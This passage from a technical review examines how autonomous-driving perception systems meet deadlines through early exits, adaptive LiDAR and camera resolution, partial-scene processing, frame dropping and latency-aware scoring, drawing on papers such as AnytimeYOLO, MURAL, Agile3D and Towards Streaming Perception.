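| ResNet-101 | 7.4% | 14.5% | 54.3% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 47.4% | 78.0% |

Cao and colleagues did little tuning of these exits, so better training could probably improve them. The system relied on the first exit to meet its deadlines. When it could choose only between the third and last exits, misses rose sharply under heavy load, but with only the first and last, it met deadlines about as well as with all four. Its average accuracy was 60.4%. If every answer had come from either the first or last exit, about 23% would have come from the first, which is wrong more than nine times in ten.

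On the Jetson Orin Nano, the only embedded computer of the three, accuracy fell from about 75% to about 20% as the load approached the board's limit. The researchers locked the processors at their highest clock speeds, so the stored run times stayed accurate. In a car whose chip slows down in the heat, stored times without a sufficient margin would make every frame late, as they did for the hypothetical classifier above.

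### Why detectors are harder

Exiting a detector early itself takes time, because the exit has to find an unknown number of objects of different sizes, while a classifier's exit returns one label for the whole image. Finding the objects takes a larger output network, called the detection head, which produces many overlapping boxes. A filtering step then removes duplicates around the same object.

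Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues added early exits to the detector YOLOv9 in *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025). On an A100 data-centre GPU, the main part of the medium-sized network took 8.1 ms and the detection head another 1.4 ms, excluding box filtering. If an exit needs 1.4 ms after the stop signal, it has to start at least 1.4 ms before the deadline.

In what Kuhse and colleagues call soft anytime inference, the system runs the head only after the signal, so there is a wait for the answer. In hard anytime inference, it runs the head at every exit, so a finished answer is always ready, but it discards most of them. Kuhse and colleagues measured both on an RTX 3090 with a smaller version of the network. The table shows the run time as a multiple of the time without exits, for two common software packages.

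| Method | TorchScript | TensorRT |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, able to stop after any block of layers | 1.03 | 1.82 |
| Hard, with three exits | 1.40 | 2.63 |

The slowdown is greater with TensorRT because it normally optimizes the network as a whole, for example by merging layers, but has to compile each block separately when the network has exits. A detector that takes 2.63 times as long as normal might miss deadlines that the ordinary version would meet, even if it can always return something.

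Detectors also need features at several resolutions to find both large and small objects. In the standard YOLOv9 layout, features at all three resolutions become available only about a third of the way through. Kuhse and colleagues rearranged the layers so that a first version of the features at each resolution is ready much sooner. To compare designs, they averaged the accuracy of the latest available answer over the whole run. The rearrangement raised the small network's score from 34.8 to 36.1. They also call the rearranged version the best of the medium-sized networks, but in their results it scored 46.3 and the standard layout scored 47.1.

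Adding the exits reduced the accuracy of the final answer only slightly. The standard medium network had a mean average precision of 67.6 without exits and between 66.6 and 67.5 with them. The small network's score fell by up to 2.2 points from 51.3. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one closely enough.

A simple alternative to a network with exits is to run a small, a medium-sized and a larger detector in turn, like a contract algorithm with growing budgets. The network with exits reached the same accuracy in about half the time when it processed 128 images at once. Its advantage is even larger for smaller batches, which matters because a car usually processes each camera frame as it arrives.

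Kuhse and colleagues didn't measure missed deadlines or test the network on an embedded computer. *Anytime YOLO*, a poster on the project, leaves open which applications would justify the overhead. In it, Kuhse, Teper and colleagues suggest heads that need less computation and detectors that need no box filtering. Other systems avoid the problem by shrinking the input or processing only part of the scene.

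### How far to trust an early answer

A confidence threshold is useful only if the confidence is informative. Researchers often calibrate each exit so that, for example, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) that this isn't enough, because the confidence describes only the current answer, not whether more computation would improve it.

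The paper's clearest example is an image that no exit can classify correctly. A well-calibrated network has low confidence in it at every exit, so the image passes through all the layers and still gets a wrong answer. The proposed method instead adjusts the exit scores to account for whether later exits are likely to do better, so this image gets a high score and leaves immediately.

This saves time, but a high score no longer means that the answer is likely to be right. A planner that treated it that way would rely on the wrong answers. A system that uses this method therefore needs one score for deciding when to stop and a separate one for the planner.

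The clock rule has a related weakness because it relies on deeper exits giving better answers. Kubaty and colleagues point out that most early-exit networks improve with depth only on average, so for a particular image, a later exit can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

An exit's average accuracy can also overstate how well it performs when a deadline forces the network to stop. In the worked example, the second exit is right for 72% of all images but for only 10% of those that fail the confidence test. Slowdowns also tend to come in heavy traffic, so a car may have to use its early exits in the scenes where they perform worst. Cao and colleagues could not have measured this effect in EdgeServing, because they drew test images at random and calculated accuracy from each exit's average.

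Yao and colleagues' network returns a label and a confidence after every stage, such as "cat" with 0.6. That may be enough for a classifier, but a detector attaches its scores to the boxes it finds. If an early exit misses a pedestrian, it produces no box, so there is no low score to warn the planner. The planner would need data on which exit produced the result, whether the deadline forced that exit, and how often that exit misses people at each distance.

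With that information, a tracker could keep tracking a pedestrian who disappears from the detections just as the detector switches to an early exit, and the planner could be more cautious about distant road that appears empty. The car could also slow down. A lower speed allows more latency for the same detection range, by the stopping formula, and this could give the network time to reach a deeper exit.

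## Lowering resolution and processing only part of the scene

Stopping a detector early adds overhead because every exit needs its own detection head. Adaptive resolution avoids this by choosing an input size for each frame that lets the whole network finish in the time available. Another approach processes only part of the scene, at full resolution. The detector can miss a small, distant pedestrian when resolution is lowered, or someone who appears in a part of the scene it skipped.

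### What a smaller input saves

A convolutional layer moves a small filter across the image and performs the same multiplications at every position. The total for one layer is

multiplications = H × W × k² × C_in × C_out

where H and W are the image's height and width, k is the filter's width, and C_in and C_out are the numbers of values the layer reads and writes at each position. Shrinking both sides of the image to 0.75 of their length multiplies the total by 0.75² = 0.5625, a saving of 44%.

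The rest of the work takes as long as before. The CPU launches the same number of kernels, the GPU still reads all the network's weights from memory, and post-processing time depends largely on the number of objects. If a detector takes 100 ms and convolutions take 80 ms of that, the smaller image reduces the total to 65 ms. On the car that He and Shi timed, all the computing for detection and tracking took 112 ms of the 522 ms total latency. Even if all of that computing time shrank in proportion to the image area, latency would fall by only 49 ms, or 9%.

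LiDAR detectors sort the laser points into a grid, whose cells are either small boxes called voxels or full-height columns called pillars. Wider pillars give a lower resolution. Soyyigit, Yao and Yun, in *MURAL*, divide one LiDAR frame, covering 60 by 60 metres, in three ways:

| Pillar width | Cells in the grid | Cells that contain points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 360,000 | 12,342 |
| 0.3 m | 40,000 | 5,024 |
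| 0.5 m | 14,400 | 2,925 |

Increasing the cell size from 0.1 m to 0.3 m reduces the total number of cells to a ninth, but the number of occupied cells only to two fifths. Layers that process the whole grid therefore speed up far more than sparse layers, which skip empty cells.

Small objects lose the most detail at lower resolution. *RESOLVE* (2026) compared LiDAR data at three sensor resolutions and found that finer data improved detection most for pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. If a camera-based detector needs a pedestrian to be a certain number of pixels tall, scaling the image to 0.75 reduces its range by a quarter, for example from 72 m to 54 m. A car travelling at 17 m/s then loses 1.06 seconds of warning. The smaller image saves at most 44% of the network's time, so it gives the car more time to stop only if the full-resolution network takes more than 2.4 seconds. As with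 the faster detector earlier, the smaller image is better when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck that is already within range.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection*, Peri, Li and colleagues (2023) compared a coarser grid with a shorter processing range. Shortening the range was the most effective way to trade accuracy for time, so they argue that detectors should skip distant objects when computing time is short. A car that does this has to drive slowly enough to stop within the shorter range.

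### Why a network fails at a new resolution

A convolutional filter works on an image of any size, so a network will run at a resolution it wasn't trained for. Its accuracy can collapse, largely because of batch normalization, a type of layer that keeps the values inside the network within a steady range. The layer computes

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where x is the incoming value, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation recorded in training, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns.

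Changing the resolution changes the mean and standard deviation of a layer's inputs. Wider pillars, for example, each hold more points and fill a larger share of the grid. Suppose a layer recorded a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, but its inputs at low resolution have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. An input of 5 is one standard deviation above the new mean, so it should be normalized to 1 before γ and β are applied, but the stored statistics make it 3. The next layer then receives an unusually strong signal from an ordinary input, and the error spreads through the network.

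Soyyigit and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on PillarNet, a LiDAR detector. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of a standard PillarNet's score with 0.1 m pillars.

| Pillar width | Trained only at 0.1 m | A separate network for each width | MURAL, one shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.128 m | 79% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.200 m | 18% | 89% | 88% |

MURAL uses the same filters at every resolution but has a separate set of normalization layers for each. In training, it processes every LiDAR frame at three pillar widths, adds up the errors and updates the shared filters once. A network trained this way without separate normalization layers was noticeably less accurate than separate networks for each resolution.

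MURAL can also run at pillar widths it never trained on. It fits a quadratic curve through each normalization parameter's values at the trained widths and uses the curve to estimate the value at the new width. This worked well between trained widths, but accuracy fell to 69% at 0.263 m, which is wider than any trained pillar.

The shared network takes up 61 MB, compared with 305 MB for five separate ones. The saving is less than 1% of the memory on the 32 GB computer used in these tests, but it matters more on boards with less memory.

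### Choosing a resolution for each frame

MURAL's scheduler picks the highest resolution that it predicts will meet the deadline:

1. It counts the LiDAR points, from which it predicts the time needed to sort them into pillars.
2. For each pillar width, it predicts how long the sparse layers will take. This depends on how many cells are occupied at each layer, which varies with the shape of the scene. The scheduler finds the numbers with max pooling, a cheap operation that fills the same cells as a convolution without doing its multiplications.
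3. It adds stored 99th-percentile times for the dense layers and for post-processing, which vary little.
4. It chooses the narrowest pillars whose total fits the remaining time, and activates the matching normalization layers.
5. The network runs.

Suppose 140 ms remain and the predicted total times on a busy street are 160 ms for narrow pillars, 119 ms for medium and 78 ms for wide. The scheduler chooses medium. On an empty road, the sparse layers have less to compute, so narrow pillars might need only 125 ms and the scheduler would choose them.

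A simpler scheduler would use the slowest measured time for each width, regardless of the scene. Soyyigit and colleagues compared this approach with MURAL's on a Jetson AGX Orin, then added MURAL's other features one by one. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the best score. None of the versions missed a deadline.

| Version | 225 ms deadline | 175 ms | 125 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest measured times | 96.2% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
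| Times predicted for each frame | 96.7% | 95.1% | 87.7% |
| More pillar widths | 97.0% | 96.1% | 89.7% |
| Empty edges of the grid cropped | 96.9% | 96.5% | 91.3% |
| Earlier detections carried forward | 100% | 99.5% | 94.0% |

Prediction helps most with a 175 ms deadline, probably because runs with narrower pillars usually meet that deadline but the slowest one does not. At 225 ms, carrying earlier detections forward adds more accuracy than all the other changes together, but it only helps with objects the detector has already found. The complete system takes about 6 ms per frame for scheduling, compared with 0.3 ms for the simple scheduler.

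These tests gave MURAL the whole GPU and six CPU cores. In a car, heat or other programs could make processing take longer than predicted. In the busy-street example, a 20% slowdown would stretch the 119 ms run to 143 ms and make the frame late. A scheduler can then multiply its next predictions by the ratio of actual to predicted time, here 1.2. The medium pillars no longer fit within the deadline, so it chooses the wide ones. This correction comes one frame late, and a system that corrects after every frame may keep switching between pillar sizes.

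The group's previous system, *VALO* (Soyyigit, Yao and Yun, 2024), can correct a timing prediction within the same frame. It checks the clock after the sparse layers and, if the remaining layers won't finish in time, discards part of the scene before running them.

### What LiDAR systems leave out

The group had tried two other ways of saving time before turning to resolution. Soyyigit, Yao and Yun (2022), in *Anytime-Lidar*, modified PointPillars, a detector with three blocks of layers and six detection heads. Each head finds objects of similar size, such as pedestrians and traffic cones. The system can skip blocks and heads, and it chooses a combination from stored tables of time and accuracy. With 80 ms left, these are its main options on a Jetson AGX Xavier:

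| Blocks | Heads | Time | Accuracy compared with the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 78.2 ms | 80.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 76.8 ms | 88.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 71.9 ms | 84.9% |

The system would choose two blocks and four heads. For the two heads it skips, it reuses earlier detections and moves them along at their last known speed. A pedestrian who has just appeared has no earlier detection, so the system misses her if it skips the pedestrian head. The ranking makes this more likely, because each head's priority is the number of frames since it last ran multiplied by the total confidence of the objects it found then. On a road without pedestrians or cones, the head that detects them ranks low, so the first person to step out may go undetected until an age limit forces the head to run.

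VALO skips parts of the scene instead of types of object. It divides a 108-metre square into 18 strips and processes as many neighbouring strips as the deadline allows, then continues from there in the next frame. On the detector CenterPoint, it met deadlines from 350 ms down to 90 ms, while Anytime-Lidar began to miss them at 155 ms. Anytime-Lidar can't reduce the time spent in CenterPoint's sparse layers, which ranged from 54 ms to 134 ms at the 99th percentile.

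VALO achieves part of its time saving without losing accuracy. Soyyigit and colleagues noticed that the detection heads computed an object's size and speed at every position, even where there was no object. Computing them only for likely objects more than halved the heads' running time. With that change, CenterPoint was as accurate with a 285 ms deadline as it had been with 350 ms.

If VALO has time to process only six strips per frame, it processes each strip every third frame. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian who appears just after her strip is processed goes undetected for an extra 200 ms, during which a car at 12 m/s travels 2.4 metres. All strips have equal priority, so this can happen directly in front of the car.

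MURAL processes the whole scene in every frame, and it was more accurate than VALO, especially when deadlines were tight and VALO had to rely on old detections. With a coarse grid, it could still miss a pedestrian who has just appeared. Someone half a metre wide spans about five of the narrowest pillars but only two of the widest. MURAL also merges the ten latest LiDAR scans, taken 50 ms apart, so that pedestrian has points in only the newest one or two. Its scores are averages over object types and distances, so they don't show how many such pedestrians it misses.

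All three papers tested detection on recorded drives, where a missed pedestrian lowers a score but doesn't affect the driving. *On Exploring Input Resolution Scaling For Anytime LiDAR Object Detection* (Soyyigit, Yao and Yun, 2026) extended the method to voxels and used it to drive a simulated car. The car consistently avoided collisions, and avoided needless stalls in complex surroundings.

### Learning which network to run

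In *Agile3D*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep about 50 separate LiDAR detectors in memory and switch between them. They argue that a single adjustable network is impractical because each new cell size requires retraining. MURAL shows that one training run can cover several sizes, at least for pillar-based detectors. But separate networks can also differ in design, which helps because different detectors do best in different scenes. The detectors fit in less than 8 GB altogether, and because they are already loaded, switching takes under 1 ms, compared with more than 200 ms to load one from disk.

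A higher resolution can lower accuracy on some kinds of object. Narrowing PointPillars' pillars from 0.16 m to 0.12 m raised its accuracy on pedestrians from 40.2% to 44.5%, but lowered it on cars from 76.0% to 69.5%. A scheduler that always picks the finest grid that meets the deadline may therefore detect cars less accurately.

Agile3D's controller receives the current LiDAR frame, earlier detections and a measure of how busy the GPU is. It first learned to copy choices from an offline search that used each detector's accuracy on each frame. It was then trained with direct preference optimization on pairs of choices, one from the search and one from an earlier version of the controller, to favor the search's choice.

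The researchers tested the controller on an Orin with a 500 ms limit while an artificial load slowed the GPU. Under this load, a reference detector took between 1.6 times (light) and 3 times (peak) its normal time. Each cell shows accuracy, then the share of late frames.

| Method | Light | Moderate | Intense | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored average times | 71.5%, 48.8% late | 70.9%, 50.0% late | 69.0%, 48.4% late | 68.2%, 37.4% late |
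| Stored times with a safety margin | 70.9%, 3.3% late | 69.8%, 0.1% late | 67.1%, 0.6% late | 66.0%, 0.7% late |
| Learned controller | 71.0%, 5.3% late | 70.2%, 0.1% late | 68.7%, 1.1% late | 66.7%, 5.6% late |

Planning with average times makes about half the frames late when a detector's average is close to the limit. Adding a margin based on how much each detector's time varies prevents most of these overruns.

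Wang and colleagues accept up to 10% late frames and therefore rate the learned controller best. It is 0.1 to 1.6 points more accurate than the table of stored times with a margin. Under peak load, however, it makes over seven times as many frames late. At two frames a second, that is one late frame every 9 seconds instead of every 68. The learned controller also takes about 8 ms to run, compared with 1 ms for the table. For a car with a real 500 ms deadline, the table with a margin looks like the better choice.

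### Full resolution near traffic lights

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, tested adaptive resolution on a network that turns a camera image directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. They retrained its image layers to work at full size and at 0.75 scale, with shared filters and separate normalization layers for each size. For each configuration, the car drove four routes across two simulated towns at three levels of traffic, for a total of 12 runs.

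With a 50 ms interval between commands, the smaller image led to many more red-light violations but barely changed how often the car left its lane. Traffic lights cover fewer pixels than lane markings.

The researchers then delayed the commands. With up to 100 ms of delay, the car completed 11 or 12 of its 12 runs. At 150 ms, collisions rose sharply. At 200 ms, the car completed at most one run, and at least ten runs included a collision.

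For delays of 100 ms or more, the researchers also lengthened the interval between commands to match, so at 200 ms the car received only five new commands a second. Old images and infrequent commands therefore both contributed to the collapse. That result may also be specific to this network, since the full-scale car that He and Shi timed had a mean latency of 522 ms.

The last experiment used both resolutions. The car normally used the smaller image, switched to full resolution within 5 m of a traffic light, and switched back once it was more than 15 m away. The table covers two settings, with delays of 50 and 100 ms in one and 100 and 150 ms in the other.

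| Resolution | Delay | Runs completed | Runs with a collision | Lane crossings per run | Red-light violations, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.75 | 50 ms | 12 | 2 | 6.7 | 42 |
| Switching | 50 or 100 ms | 12 | 0 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Always full | 100 ms | 11 | 1 | 9.8 | 14 |
| Always 0.75 | 100 ms | 12 | 3 | 11.3 | 43 |
| Switching | 100 or 150 ms | 12 | 0 | 10.8 | 17 |
| Always full | 150 ms | 11 | 7 | 66.5 | 18 |

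Switching cut red-light violations by about two thirds compared with the smaller image, to nearly the same number as full resolution. Its advantage over constant full resolution is that the car spends less time with the longer delay. This is clear in the slower setting, where full resolution led to collisions in 7 of 12 runs and switching led to none. The other differences in collisions were one to three runs and could easily be due to chance.

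The trigger was an oracle, meaning the simulator told the car where the traffic lights were. Weng and Yun suggest using a map instead, which would work for permanent lights but not for temporary ones at roadworks. A map-based trigger also wouldn't help with pedestrians, because a map can't predict where they will step out.

The delays were also assumed. The 50 ms in the first setting is slightly optimistic, because by the area calculation a network that takes 100 ms at full size needs at least 56 ms at 0.75 scale. Even with switching, the car ran more than one red light per run on average.

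### Processing urgent regions first

An ordinary network spends as much computation on a patch of sky as on a person in front of the car. Researchers call this algorithmic priority inversion, after the scheduling fault in which less urgent work delays more urgent work.

One remedy is to cut the image into regions and process the urgent ones first. A fast LiDAR program finds nearby objects and their distances, and the system crops the matching rectangles from the camera image. Each crop becomes a separate job with its own deadline. The system rounds the crops to a few standard sizes so the GPU can process several of the same size together. If the classifier has early exits, an urgent crop can interrupt a less urgent one between stages. When a newer crop of the same object arrives, the system discards the older one.

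Setting a crop's deadline at the time to collision leaves no time for braking. A car travelling at 12 m/s reaches a pedestrian 40 m away in 3.33 seconds, but it has to start braking within 1.58 seconds to stop in time at a moderate deceleration. Ranking crops by time to collision may still put them in the right order, but a crop that meets this deadline could be finished too late to prevent a crash.

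Cropping works well for a distant pedestrian because it keeps her at full resolution. A crop of 64 by 128 pixels covers only 0.3% of a 1920 by 1280 image, so processing it takes little computation. But the system crops only what the LiDAR detects, so if she reflects too few laser points, the classifier never processes her pixels.

### Packing regions into a smaller image

*CSRAP* (Sakib, Hu and Abdelzaher, 2025) runs a detector on the full image only at intervals, for example once every ten frames. In between, the system uses pixel motion to estimate how known objects have moved. It cuts out the regions around these objects, shrinks some of the regions and packs them into a smaller image called a canvas, which the detector processes in one run.

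The scheduler tries to keep the highest uncertainty of any object as low as possible. For each object, it calculates

U = w(t − t₀)/A(r)

where t − t₀ is the time since the detector last inspected the object, A(r) is the expected accuracy after shrinking it to scale r, and w combines the object's importance with how quickly its position becomes uncertain. Small canvases allow frequent inspections with less detail, while large ones allow fewer inspections with more.

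In the paper's example, the system fully inspects one frame in four. For the other three, it can process three canvases of 128 by 128 pixels or one of 512 by 512. To fit a nearby pedestrian 128 pixels tall on a small canvas with six other objects, the system would have to shrink her to about 0.3 of her size, or 38 pixels. At the same scale, a distant pedestrian 30 pixels tall would shrink to only 9.

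Suppose frames arrive every 100 ms, the distant pedestrian's weight is 1, and the detector's accuracy on her is 10% at 9 pixels and 50% at 30 pixels. With small canvases, her uncertainty rises to 0.1/0.1 = 1. With one large canvas halfway between full inspections, it rises to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the scheduler would choose the large canvas. The formula therefore helps the system detect a small pedestrian, provided it is already tracking her.

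Sakib and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives with a Jetson Orin Nano, and it was consistently more accurate than earlier methods.

### A pedestrian outside every chosen region

A person who steps out between full inspections has no known region, so CSRAP's formula doesn't apply to her. At ten frames a second, with a full inspection every ten frames, the next one may not come for 0.9 seconds. For a car moving at 7 m/s with a pedestrian 12 m ahead, the stopping formula allows only 0.69 seconds for the whole chain.

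*CARE* (2026) tested a remedy in simulation. Its system uses a fraction of the LiDAR points and normally concentrates them where objects are expected from past detections, but it reserves some for objects that a camera has just detected. In one scenario, a pedestrian darted out from behind a parked vehicle while the system was using 10% of the points. With the camera, the system detected the pedestrian at about 15 m and the car braked in all five runs. Without it, the system detected the pedestrian at 11.9 m and the car braked in three of five. No run ended in a collision. The camera made no difference when a vehicle cut in, because a large vehicle reflects enough laser points to be detected without it.

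The camera detections in this test came from the simulator, not from a real detector. The result held when the researchers removed up to 40% of the detections and delayed the rest by two frames. A real detector would also need computing time on every frame, which would reduce the saving.

A system could instead process the whole scene at low resolution in every frame and at full resolution about once a second. The frequent coarse pass would detect someone who steps out nearby, because a nearby person is large in the image. Detecting a distant pedestrian can wait for the detailed pass. When the car is travelling at 17 m/s and the pedestrian is 72 m away, the allowable latency is 1.75 seconds, so a wait of 0.9 seconds would leave 0.85 seconds for everything else. The hardest case for this design is someone close to the car who still covers few pixels, such as a child partly hidden behind a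 parked car.

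## Dropping frames and lowering the frame rate

A system that uses a coarser image or a partial scan still does some work on every frame. It can also save time by skipping some frames completely. It gets no information from the skipped frames, but its results can be much more current because new frames no longer wait behind old ones.

### A queue that never catches up

Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 33.3 ms and a network takes 50 ms to process each one. In two seconds the camera delivers 60 frames and the network processes 40. The age of the results depends on which 40 frames it processes.

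A first-in, first-out queue keeps every frame and gives the network the oldest one. If the numbering starts at 0, the camera captures frame n at 33.3n ms and the network finishes it at 50(n + 1) ms, so

latency = 50(n + 1) − 33.3n = 50 + 16.7n ms

Each result is 16.7 ms older than the one before.

In a one-place queue, each new frame replaces the one waiting. The network finishes frame 0 at 50 ms and takes frame 1, which has waited 16.7 ms. At 100 ms, frame 3 arrives and replaces frame 2, and the network starts on it immediately. The pattern then repeats, so the system drops every third frame and latency alternates between 50 and 67 ms.

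| Time | First-in, first-out: frames waiting | Latency of the latest result | One-place queue: frames dropped | Latency of the latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 | 200 ms | 5 | 67 ms |
| 1 s | 10 | 367 ms | 10 | 67 ms |
| 1.5 s | 15 | 533 ms | 15 | 67 ms |
| 2 s | 20 | 700 ms | 20 | 67 ms |

After two seconds, the first queue's latest result is so old that a car travelling at 12 m/s has moved 8.4 metres since the camera captured the frame. With the one-place queue, the car has moved 0.8 metres. After a minute, the first queue's results would be 20 seconds old. Both queues give 20 results a second, so dropping a third of the frames doesn't reduce the number of results.

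A frame in the one-place queue waits less than P, the time between frames, so latency stays below P + C, where C is the network's run time. Here that bound is 83 ms. When C is at least as long as P, the next result arrives C later, so the data in use is never older than P + 2C, or 133 ms. In this example, its age reaches 117 ms.

Apollo and Autoware process only the newest message. *ADPerf* replayed recorded LiDAR data to Apollo at 20 sweeps a second, twice its default rate, and Apollo dropped 52.7% of them. Autoware dropped 6.8% in simulation.

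The one-place queue can't help when the network itself is slow. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving on its last command while they computed the next one. Astra, the fastest model, issued motion commands a median of 4.9 seconds after its previous request. The car typically travelled about 4 metres between when the camera captured the last image the model used and when the car accepted the command.

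### Four ways to process fewer frames

A system that drops frames on arrival does so as soon as a new frame arrives and the queue is full. The one-place queue above drops the older frame. If it dropped the new frame instead, latency in the example could reach 100 ms.

Dropping on expiry means discarding a frame once it has waited too long. If a first-in, first-out queue uses only this rule, the data age stays near the limit. For example, if frames expire after 100 ms, the queue fills until the network always takes a frame that is about to expire, and latency settles at 133 to 150 ms.

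With planned skipping, the system chooses which frames to process by a rule, such as every second frame, or by their content. *Perceive What Matters* (2026) ran its object detector and body-pose network only on frames that seemed to need them, which cut the average processing time per frame by up to 27.5%. That figure doesn't measure how up to date the results were.

Lowering the sensor rate makes the camera capture fewer frames. This also saves the work of transferring and preparing the extra frames, but leaves fewer frames for other programs to use.

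The table compares these methods for the same 50 ms network.

| Method | Results per second | Latency | Oldest data in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the newest frame | 20 | 50–67 ms | 117 ms |
| First-in, first-out, frames expire after 100 ms | 20 | 133–150 ms | 200 ms |
| Process every second frame | 15 | 50 ms | 117 ms |
| Slow the camera to 20 frames a second | 20 | 50 ms | 100 ms |

The slower camera gives the freshest data because each frame arrives just as the network becomes free. This works only if the network reliably finishes within 50 ms, so a designer would need to leave some margin and keep a one-place queue for runs that take longer.

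### The settings in ROS 2

Autoware's programs exchange frames and results as messages through ROS 2, the current version of ROS. ROS's *Quality of Service settings* describes three settings that affect old messages.

When the history setting is "keep last", the depth setting limits how many messages the queue holds. A depth of 1 gives the one-place queue, but the default is 10. In the example above, a ten-place queue would fill in about a second, after which the network would always take the oldest of the ten frames. Latency would settle at 350 to 367 ms, more than five times as long as with a depth of 1. ROS 2 also has a predefined profile for sensor data, which uses a smaller queue and doesn't guarantee that every message arrives.

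The ROS 2 Lifespan policy drops a message if too much time passes between its publication and its reception. That time doesn't include any delay between the camera's exposure and the driver software publishing the image. ROS 2 drops expired messages silently, so a system that needs to know how many frames it is losing has to count them itself. The driver-assistance software openpilot, for example, sets a limit on dropped frames.

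The deadline setting sets the longest expected gap between messages. A longer gap triggers an event that the developer's code can respond to, but the setting itself doesn't drop anything. The first-in, first-out detector in the example would pass this check with a limit of 60 ms because it publishes a result every 50 ms, even when those results are 20 seconds old. To catch old data, a program has to compare the capture time in each message with the current time.

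The deadline setting can also cut off communication. If a subscriber requests a deadline and the publisher doesn't offer one at least as strict, ROS 2 doesn't connect them. A developer who adds a deadline only on the receiving side can therefore stop all camera images from arriving.

### Scoring whatever answer is ready

Researchers usually score a detector by comparing its output with the image it processed, however long that took. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed streaming accuracy, which compares the latest available output with the world as it is at that moment. For each frame time t_i, the score uses the output

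φ(t_i) = the latest output j with s_j < t_i

where s_j is the time at which output j became available. It then compares that output with the true positions of the objects at t_i, using any ordinary accuracy measure. A slow detector loses points because the objects have moved, and a skipped frame still counts because the system has to give some answer for it.

They tested detectors on street video at 30 frames a second, using a GTX 1080 Ti desktop GPU. The scores are average precision.

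| Setup | Run time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate detector, scored the usual way | 701 ms | 38.0 |
| The same detector, streaming | 701 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector that keeps up with the camera | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium detector that skips frames | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Medium detector that sometimes waits for a fresh frame | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with predicted motion | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same, with a larger image | 93 ms | 17.8 |
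| Larger image and predicted motion, unlimited GPUs (simulated) | 93 ms | 20.3 |

The medium detector skips about 40% of the frames, yet it scored twice as high as the fast one, which follows the common rule of thumb that a detector should finish within one frame interval. Even unlimited GPUs recovered only about half of the original score of 38.0, because more processors let the system handle more frames but don't shorten the time each frame takes. Scores fell most for small objects. The accurate detector's score for them dropped from 17.0 to 0.9, probably because a small object only has to move a short distance to leave its old box.

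### When waiting beats starting at once

The row in which the detector sometimes waits for the next frame is the paper's oddest result. The medium detector takes 56.7 ms per frame, so when it finishes its first, the newest one available is already 23 ms old and another will arrive in 10 ms. Starting at once gives the next result at 113 ms with a latency of 80 ms, while waiting gives it at 123 ms with a latency of only 57 ms. Over a long run, waiting lowers the average age of the data in use from about 100 ms to 90 ms.

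Li and colleagues turned this into a rule that needs only the run time. If a run finishes at time s and the next will take r, both in frame intervals, the detector waits when

τ(s + r) < τ(s)

where τ(t) is the fractional part of t. Here s and r are both 1.7, so s + r is 3.4. Since 0.4 is less than 0.7, the detector waits.

For the 50 ms network, the benefit of waiting depends on when the data's age is measured. At the frame times that the score uses, the data is on average 2.67 frames old without waiting and 2.5 with it. This difference arises because, without waiting, every second result becomes available exactly at a frame time, and the score counts only results available before then. Averaged over all moments, the data is 83 ms old under both schedules.

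Li and colleagues tested the rule in 13 detector settings. In 11 of them, the score rose by up to 1.1 points or stayed the same. In the other two, where run times were close to one frame interval, it fell by 0.1 and 0.2 points. They attribute these losses to variation in the run time, which the rule assumes is constant. The variation would be larger on a hot or busy embedded computer.

### Predicting through the delay

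Most later work tries to predict where objects will be when the result is ready. StreamYOLO, an early successor, predicted their positions one frame ahead. *4DSegStreamer* (2025) points out that predicting a single frame ahead can't suit a changing delay, and describes later methods that predict several future frames and choose the one that best matches the actual delay. *Bend the Clock* (2026) applies the idea to event cameras, with a detector that directly predicts the boxes for the moment its output becomes available.

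*Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 3D detection on a Jetson AGX Orin. Many 3D detectors combine the current images with features from earlier frames, and training at a fixed frame rate makes them rely on even spacing. When run times vary and the system skips frames, the spacing becomes irregular and accuracy falls, even before counting the error from the delay itself. In the paper's tests, a half-second interval between frames cut accuracy by 14.8%. The proposed system gives the network the actual time between frames, predicts each object's path, and moves the boxes along that path as the result ages. It kept about 80% of its offline accuracy on the Orin.

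Allowing for latency can also change which detector looks best. Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, score each detection at the moment inference ends. On an RTX 3090, BEVFusion, which combines cameras and LiDAR, beats the LiDAR-only TransFusion-L by 68.4 to 64.3 on ordinary accuracy. It loses by 49.2 to 53.6 on the latency-aware score because it takes 119 ms, while TransFusion-L takes 80 ms. With faster inference software, both finish within 20 ms and BEVFusion leads again. Merging nine LiDAR sweeps instead of three raises ordinary accuracy from 52.5 to 56.3 but lowers the latency-aware score from 50.3 to 43.7.

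A lower latency-aware score doesn't necessarily mean much worse driving. When Tanaka and colleagues fed a planner perfect detections that were 500 ms late, the latency-aware score fell from 100 to 78.2, but the simulated driving score fell only from 0.928 to 0.898. But Weng and Yun's simulated car could hardly complete a route with a 200 ms delay. One likely reason is that Weng and Yun delayed the steering commands themselves, while Tanaka and colleagues delayed only the detections of other road users.

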